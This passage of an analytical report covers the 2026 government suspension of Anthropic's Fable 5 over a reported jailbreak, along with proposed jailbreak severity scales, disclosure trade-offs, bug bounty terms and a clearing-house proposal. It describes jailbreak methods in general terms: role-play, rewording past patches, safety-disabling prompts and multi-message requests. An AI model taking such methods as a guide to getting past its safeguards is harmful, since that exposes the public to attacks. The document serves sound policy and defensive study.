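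The comparison shows that an attacker would have gained little from the answers the researchers obtained. But the researchers used published and planted flaws, which weaker models can find, so their test could not have shown whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find.

The administration's best argument depends on this gap in capability. An official told Axios that the government considered other models less of a threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On that view, a small bypass of Fable 5 is more worrying than the same bypass of Haiku 4.5 because the underlying model can do far more damage. David Sacks, a White House adviser, likewise argued that a bypass allowing people to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

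The argument justifies further testing, but some officials claimed that the danger was already real. According to Fox Business, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither Anthropic's nor Moussouris's description of the report supports this. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon was not claiming to have done so. The other five companies might have found something worse, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

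The news site Semafor also reported that people in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Semafor could not say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had included no details, only the demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

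In both accounts, Anthropic kept the model online after officials asked the company to withdraw it. In calls that Politico described, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic could reasonably have thought it was declining to withdraw a product over a trivial finding, while officials heard a refusal to deal with a threat. The two sides still disagree about whether the company offered to repair the flaw, and most of the evidence on that comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. They also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat. The source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

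A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. If so, officials were responding to the company's attitude as well as to the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI exports may need restricting, suspected a further motive, citing the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes.

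Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no leading developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. This follows if every model has such jailbreaks, as most specialists believe. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that same month that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. But officials meant to apply the stricter standard only to models at or above the level of Mythos.

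### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they worked with several agencies for the rest of June. The US official who spoke to Axios said the company arrived wanting to prove that it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, judged its changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more.

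The result was a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the answers in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this drawback but gave no figure for it, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the 99% block rate.

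Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that also found the flaws when Anthropic compared them. An attacker who wanted only what the Amazon researchers got could therefore still have tried to get it from Opus 4.8, while a programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier has to use a weaker model. This drawback is justified only if the technique could have made Fable 5 produce something more dangerous. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model worse for defenders, and after Fable 5 returned she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" in another post on Luta Security's site.

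On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access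 to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

### What a narrow finding did to access

The Amazon researchers' technique got Fable 5 to give a few answers of a kind that other models gave freely, and every user then lost the model for 19 days. Those users included defenders and, according to the MP Al Carns, British hospitals, companies and researchers. The shutdown could affect everyone because the model ran only as a service that its owner could turn off. Several European politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on technology that a foreign government can have switched off.

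This case counts against the argument that jailbreaks counter concentrated control, because the government ended up with more control than before. OpenAI, which was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time, limited the first release to vetted partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". But the researchers were not trying to widen access, and a single case cannot show how governments usually respond to jailbreaks.

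Other findings from the same spring suggest that the jailbreak's severity does not explain the suspension. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but there was no shutdown. CNAS notes that, according to the safety report published with Fable 5, the institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. This looks at least as worrying as Amazon's finding, yet officials did not stop the launch. They may have reacted differently because of who raised the concern and when, or because of how the company responded. The new executive order and the quarrel with the Pentagon make it even harder to generalise from this case.

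It is also unclear whether the suspension prevented any harm. No public evidence links the technique to an attack, but the model was available for only three days before the shutdown, so attackers had little time to use it. By 16 June, Moussouris and several journalists had publicly described the basic idea, so anyone could have tried it if Fable 5 had still been online without the new classifier.

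### Two scales for severity

Much of the dispute was about how severe the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. CNAS and Anthropic each proposed a method, within days of one another. CNAS wants the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then judge it on four criteria. Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale also has four criteria but covers only computer security.

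| What it measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain beyond the tools they already have | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the jailbreak works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| Whether it works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task | No separate criterion | Depth |
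| How easily other people can get hold of the method | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS describes levels for each criterion but gives no formula for combining them. It calls for stronger and faster responses to higher risks. These could range from a patch to identity checks or withdrawing public access. The government could also help protect the systems attackers are likely to target.

Anthropic adds up the scores on its four criteria and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets the highest score for capability gain if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. Anthropic scores the prompting skill required separately,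 under ease of weaponization, so a jailbreak that is very hard to use can still score high for capability gain.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, when no quick repair exists or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

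If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding had a capability gain of zero and would also be rated CJS-0, but if the officials who spoke of Mythos's full abilities were right, the gain would be near the top. Using the scale could not have ended the dispute by itself, but both sides could then have tested whether the technique gets anything from Fable 5 that attackers cannot get elsewhere.

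### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the capability-gain rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines one jailbroken model that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool can, and another that finds it today. The cases in the table also differ in whether the person who discovered the jailbreak has posted the method.

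| Situation | Capability gain | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, a trusted reporter keeps the method confidential | High, because no other tool can find the flaw | 0 | The other three scores set the minimum level |
| December 2021, the method is online | High | Full score | A higher total, and so the same level or a higher one |
| Today, the method is online | 0, because every scanner detects the flaw | Not scored | CJS-0 |

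The model gives the same answer in every row. Posting the method raises the score in 2021 because more attackers can use it, but makes no difference today because attackers gain nothing from it. A jailbreak that worked only for Log4Shell would get no points for breadth in 2021. Reviewers could still raise its level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

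A jailbreak's rating can also rise over time. Suppose someone posts a method that gets only textbook answers from today's model, so it is rated CJS-0 and posting it seems harmless. If the same method works on a much stronger model a year later, the capability gain is no longer zero, and the method already has the full score for discoverability. This is a realistic risk, since a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. A rating of zero therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular date and does not guarantee that the method is safe to publish.

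### Criticisms of the scales and what followed

Anthropic modelled its draft on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea of a shared language but warns that CVSS has a poor record as a guide to what to fix first. A CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using these scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a method that accounts for more context.

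The draft for jailbreaks has a similar gap, because none of Anthropic's four criteria covers what the model can access. The same jailbreak might do little harm in a customer-service chatbot and a great deal in a model that can operate a company's servers. CNAS's depth criterion comes closer because it covers whether a jailbreak lasts through long autonomous tasks, but it leaves out access too.

Another problem is that the scores are added, so a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly can still get a high total by being broad, easy to use and public. Reviewers are not allowed under the rules to lower that total. Multiplying the scores, as in an estimate of expected harm, would keep such a jailbreak from scoring so high.

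Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. The Fable 5 case illustrates the conflict of interest, since Anthropic helped write rules under which the finding that led to its product's suspension would probably not count. Amazon also helped draft the rules, which offers some protection, but it is an investor in Anthropic. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, reports that AI companies already dispute the severity of outside testers' findings and decide alone how quickly to respond. With a scale, a company would at least have to say which score it disputes.

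Resilient Cyber would prefer to merge the work with a scoring system for AI flaws from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. Resilient Cyber's author fears that each company and regulator will otherwise invent its own scale and nobody will be able to compare the results. The author is a founding member of the OWASP project, and so is not neutral either.

The industry has since moved some way towards a common scale. On 10 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. The proposal may keep the companies from using rival scales, but it comes from the companies whose models it would rate. CNAS wanted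 government agencies to reproduce and score each jailbreak themselves, so that an official deciding whether to shut down a model would not have to choose between the word of its owner and that of whoever reported the flaw.

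## Publish, report or keep quiet: the rules for people who find jailbreaks

Someone who finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards can publish it, report it privately to the company or tell nobody. People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued about the same choice for decades. Supporters of "full disclosure" publish every detail at once, so that users can protect themselves and the vendor has to act. Others keep what they find secret, either to avoid helping attackers or to use or sell it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, often a few months.

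AI companies have adopted only parts of this system. In August 2024 none had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak on biology. In return, the finder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal the method without the company's consent.

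### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

Coordinated disclosure works best when the vendor can fix the exact flaw. Programmers can usually stop a software attack by correcting the faulty line of code. A company that learns of a jailbreak usually trains the model or a classifier to recognise the method, but a reworded version may still work, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT in 2023.

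OpenAI once excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty partly because, according to its 2024 rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, safety issues in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google gives a similar reason today, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples.

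The two positions are partly about different things. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a company can deal with a particular method within weeks, but the underlying weakness remains and people will find other methods. That is a good reason to keep researching, but not to refuse reports of methods that already work.

The company behind a closed chatbot can protect everyone at once by updating its own service, though the danger lasts until the fix is ready. A vendor of ordinary software has to wait for customers to install a patch, and attackers can study the patch and target customers who have not installed it. Developers of open-weight models cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

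A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so publishing it as soon as the first company has a fix exposes the others' users. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. This is extra work for the finder, and some companies have no suitable place to send the report.

Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that adapts the software rules to these differences. The policy treats universal jailbreaks, and serious weaknesses in safeguards against computer attacks or biological weapons, as security flaws. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other companies whose models could have the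 same flaw.

For most other failures, such as flattery or hate speech, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a fix is feasible and whether publicity would help people choose safer products. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model. This division is sensible because a method that unlocks help with a pathogen could do far more harm in a day than a prompt that makes a chatbot swear would do in two months online.

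### Arguments for publishing at once

People who find a jailbreak can rarely tell who else has found it. This weakens a common argument for immediate publication, that attackers already know the method and so publishing it only warns everyone else. Even if a few criminals do know it, publishing it makes it available to everyone.

They also argue that companies ignore private reports and respond to embarrassment. Some evidence supports this, including a report to xAI that apparently went unanswered. However, a finder can pressure a company by setting a deadline, which gives it a chance to act before attackers see the method.

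The public also has an interest in knowing when safeguards are weak, particularly if a company advertises them as strong. A finder can usually inform the public without publishing a working prompt. A reader of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, can learn that Grok's safeguards were far cheaper to break than Claude's without learning how to break either. But readers then have to trust the tester. An independent expert who sees the full method can reduce that problem, as Moussouris did with the Amazon report, although the public then has to trust the expert.

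### Arguments for waiting

The main objection to publishing a jailbreak is that people can use it before the company blocks it. Defenders of publishing reply that this gap is short because a company can update a closed model quickly. But the gap is short only if the company notices the post and already knows how to block the method. A warning about a software flaw lets users protect themselves by switching off the faulty program until it is fixed, but a warning about a jailbreak does not, because the likely victims are other people, who may never have used the chatbot.

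Publication also gives unskilled people a method they could not have invented. One reply is that many published prompts soon stop working and that most people who copy them want something harmless. This is a fair defence of publishing a trick for getting erotic stories, but a much weaker one for the most dangerous subjects, where the harm depends on very few users.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on how many attackers already have the method and how the company responds. Suppose 10 attackers are already using a jailbreak, publishing it raises the number to 1,000, and the publicity makes the company block it within 2 days. A private report leads to a fix in 14 days, but if the company ignores the report, the finder publishes after 60 days. The table counts "attacker-days", each of which is one day on which one attacker can use the method. The last column assumes that 1,000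 attackers had the method from the start.

| Finder's choice | Attacker-days if 10 already use it | Attacker-days if 1,000 already use it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Report privately, and the company fixes it | 140 | 14,000 |
| Report privately, get no response, then publish | 2,600 | 62,000 |
| Tell nobody for a year | 3,650 | 365,000 |

When few attackers have the method, reporting it privately to the company first is much safer than publishing it if the company responds, and only somewhat worse if it does not. With these numbers, a private report is better if the chance that the company will act is above about 24%. When attackers already use the method widely, publishing is better because it speeds up the fix without adding many attackers. That advantage disappears if publicity does not make the company act faster.

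The example counts all attackers equally, which a finder should not do. If the 990 people who learn of the method from a post only want to write spam, they may matter less than the original 10. Secrecy also looks better if nobody else has found the method, but the finder cannot know whether that is true or how long it will stay true.

### Academic jailbreak papers

Academics publish jailbreaks too, but some security researchers doubt that most of these papers are useful. Javier Rando argued on ICLR Blogposts, an essay site linked to a machine-learning conference, that the field had become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to a contest in which researchers tried to beat one another's scores at recognising images. He thinks many jailbreak papers raise attack success rates by a few percentage points without explaining anything new about why safeguards fail.

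Researchers already know that role-play can get past a refusal, so another fictional scenario adds little. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch also adds little, because they know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando wants researchers to attack defences that their makers claim are robust, or to study new kinds of system, such as agents that act on a user's behalf.

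Colleagues gave Rando three main replies. The first was that researchers find it hard to judge the importance of their work in advance. The second was that even minor papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The third was that systems have become more robust in practice, so the research may be working. Rando largely accepted the second point but thought the same people could learn more by working on better questions. Although every system had still failed against some attack, Rando attributed most of the gains in robustness to closed systems with many components, which protect users but are hard for outsiders to study.

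The criticism is about scientific value and does not settle whether a paper is dangerous. Researchers may learn nothing from a slight variation on a known trick, but it may still give an amateur a working prompt. A paper that reveals a new kind of weakness may be well worth publishing, but its authors have the strongest reason to warn the companies first. Rando's test also does not apply to testing one company's live service, because it is useful for that company to learn that a familiar method still works.

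### What the companies accept

The rules below come from companies' own pages and from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, and date from between January and August 2026.

| Company and route | Who can report a jailbreak | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic consents |
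| Anthropic, computer-security jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Nothing about the findings without consent |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Jailbreaks out of scope, with possible exceptions | Case by case | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Google | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form | None | No jailbreak programme sets terms |
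| Meta | Jailbreaks out of scope | None | No jailbreak programme sets terms |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Anyone, by email | None | No jailbreak programme sets terms |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted testers free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers. They have to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which they must keep secret. Anthropic grades the answers with an unpublished rubric and decides how much to pay. The confidentiality rules cover jailbreaks that it has already fixed, details of its classifiers and the names of other participants. But Anthropic may store, share or publish the testers' data indefinitely.

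OpenAI's biology bounty also started with a narrow task. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five questions with a single prompt, in a new chat and without triggering moderation. A method that spread the request over many messages would apparently not win the full prize, although attackers use such methods. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

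OpenAI's public programme is broader but mostly excludes jailbreaks. It opened in March for problems such as a prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will not pay for a jailbreak that only produces rude language or facts that a search engine would find. It may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a clear fix, so a serious jailbreak on another subject could qualify.

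Anthropic's channel for computer-security jailbreaks comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Finders do not have to sign an NDA, and they may tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel so open because of political pressure after the government suspended Fable 5, since biology jailbreaks are no less dangerous. That is plausible, given that Anthropic announced the channel on the day the controls ended. But the subjects also differ in that defenders can repair the software a jailbroken model attacks, whereas nobody can quickly protect the population against a new pathogen.

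In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a public form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. In May, the rules of its software bounty also gave an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to send a jailbreak about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic did not explain on the form what would happen next, whether it would pay the sender or when the sender could publish.

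People who report a significant jailbreak to Anthropic can also expect the government to learn of it. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the government of such jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response. This allows independent testing, but after the suspension of Fable 5, people who find jailbreaks may reasonably wonder what officials will do with a private report.

### Secrecy after a fix

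An NDA that lasts until the company has fixed a jailbreak protects the public, but one with no end date also protects the company from embarrassment and may stop a finder from warning others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that neither company's biology terms clearly allow participants to report a jailbreak to another company whose model it also unlocks.

Anthropic gives people who find biology jailbreaks no date for making the details public, but it handles flaws in other people's software differently. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic uses Claude to find flaws in widely used open-source programs, tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaws before the details become public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers the flaws that Anthropic finds and generally leaves out those that outsiders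 report to it.

Some of this difference is justified, because a blocked jailbreak may work again if reworded or may still work on a rival's model. That is a reason to withhold the full prompt and the model's answers, but not to hide that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA along these lines, which would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected companies before then.

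Strict terms may also drive away the testers companies most want. Many comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one person with a professional interest in the subject called signing an NDA "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away, but Pliny refused to join an Anthropic bounty because of a disagreement over open data, which suggests that some do. A rejected tester may also post the method or sell it. Anthropic has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

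### Companies that do not answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, using the address that the company's bounty rules give for problems with its models. The email had screenshots of very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply.

This is a single report, described only by its sender. xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without replying, but a finder who hears nothing can't know that, and so can't judge whether publishing would now be safe. Acknowledging a report takes little effort, and Anthropic promises to do so within three business days for people who report software flaws.

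Google's reporting system is even less useful to people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it and found that a user can mark an answer with a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no confirmation that anyone has received the complaint. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but doesn't promise to act on reports. Both are designed for reporting bad answers and have no place to explain the method that produced them. Someone with a universal jailbreak would therefore have to submit the answers one at a time, and Google could fix some of them without learning what they had in common.

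The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a C+ each for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The category covers much more than jailbreak reports, so companies with the same grade may treat people who find jailbreaks differently.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove it was negligent, as legal scholars warned in 2024. The incentive is real, but there is no evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Ignoring reports may also be a bad legal strategy, since the sender keeps a copy of the email and a court could ask why the company did nothing.

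Open channels also attract many bad reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that technology companies say they are receiving large numbers of poorly researched bug reports written by AI. Jailbreak reports could be even slower to check, because a company may need a biologist to tell whether a chatbot's alarming answer is correct. These problems could justify asking for evidence in a standard form and closing reports that lack it, but they don't justify having no suitable form at all.

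### What has changed since August

Since Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their criticism on 3 August 2026, companies have done more to speed up their own responses than to give new rights to people who find jailbreaks. On 1 September OpenAI said that a team on call around the clock would investigate new jailbreaks and that it was working with other companies on a common rating system. The Frontier Model Forum proposed one in November, Ferreira reported. If companies publish the scores, a shared scale could address the complaint that they grade reports by rules nobody else can see.

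OpenAI also raised its rewards for software flaws in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with bonuses. She does not mention jailbreaks. The top reward for a software flaw is more than three times the $50,000 OpenAI offered in July for a universal biology jailbreak, although few finders of either will earn the maximum.

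None of these changes allows an uninvited researcher to report a biology jailbreak and publish an account of it after a fixed time.

### Account bans, copyright law and safe harbours

A person who tests a chatbot without permission usually breaks its terms of use, even if they plan to report what they find. The most likely penalty is a ban, which can be serious for a researcher who depends on the account and may come before they have finished collecting evidence. The company could also sue, although it would have to weigh the bad publicity of suing someone who had tried to help.

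In the United States, some researchers also worried about copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The government reviews possible exceptions every three years, and researchers asked for one that would cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian of Congress refused the request in October 2024, following the Copyright Office's advice.

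The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account bans, which an exception to Section 1201 would not remove. It was also not persuaded that typing prompts into a chatbot usually involves breaking a digital lock. The refusal left researchers without explicit protection, but it did not mean that jailbreaking a chatbot breaks copyright law.

One remedy for restrictive terms of service and account bans is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and within set rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts. To keep criminals from using the technical one as cover, companies could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers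 in advance, or offer a fair appeal after a ban.

The researchers need protection from both account closures, which can end a study, and legal threats when the results appear. Longpre and colleagues added in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that companies should accept standard reports on a wide range of AI flaws, protect the people who send them and pass the reports to everyone affected.

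Anthropic has adopted part of this. In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its sole judgement, look for flaws in good faith and follow its guidelines. The promise does not mention account bans. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who do.

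The guidelines also fit jailbreaks badly. They forbid testers to keep any data they collect. That rule makes sense for break-ins to customer databases, but someone reporting a jailbreak has to keep the model's answers as evidence. Testers must also do no more than is needed to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that a jailbreak is universal requires trying it on many forbidden questions. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the rules, has a separate label for programmes with an AI safe harbour. Anthropic's entry left that field blank, which may just be an oversight.

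Transluce says it may give no advance warning to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has retaliated against researchers. This puts some pressure on companies to offer researchers that protection if they want to hear about flaws before the public does. If early publication causes harm, though, the people harmed will usually be outsiders who had no say in the company's policy.

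### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, as a longer-term solution, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports about every company's models. A finder would submit a single report. The organisation would check who the finder was, grade the jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside experts, and alert all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, it would help the finder publish and would pay the finder from a fund supported by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

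Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process through which developers could tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information. But an agreement among companies does not give outsiders who find jailbreaks a place to report them, or let the public see how often the members use it.

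Software security has had a body of this kind since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute receives reports of flaws, works with all the affected vendors and publishes advisories after they have issued fixes, and no vendor can keep a finding secret forever. In July 2026, researchers at six American universities released FLARE-AI, open-source software for passing reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see it as a first step towards the same system for AI.

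FLARE-AI is at an early stage. AI companies can choose whether to engage with it, so it could not have made xAI reply to Barton-Cooper. But a neutral body that received the same report could have recorded when it told the company and published that date later, which would have been more credible than one researcher's word. Such a body can also set a good deadline more easily, because it can see whether the same jailbreak still works on another company's model.

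A clearing house would have risks of its own. Criminals and foreign governments would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models. The clearing house could reduce this danger by deleting the full prompts after the companies had received them, but that would make it harder to check whether an old method had started working again. It would also have to stay independent of the companies that paid for it, especially when it graded their models.

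Identity checks would put off some of the people a clearing house most needed to reach. Many well-known jailbreakers use pseudonyms, and those who believe all methods should be public would object to any embargo. It would mainly help people like Barton-Cooper, who wanted to report a dangerous jailbreak but could not get an answer.
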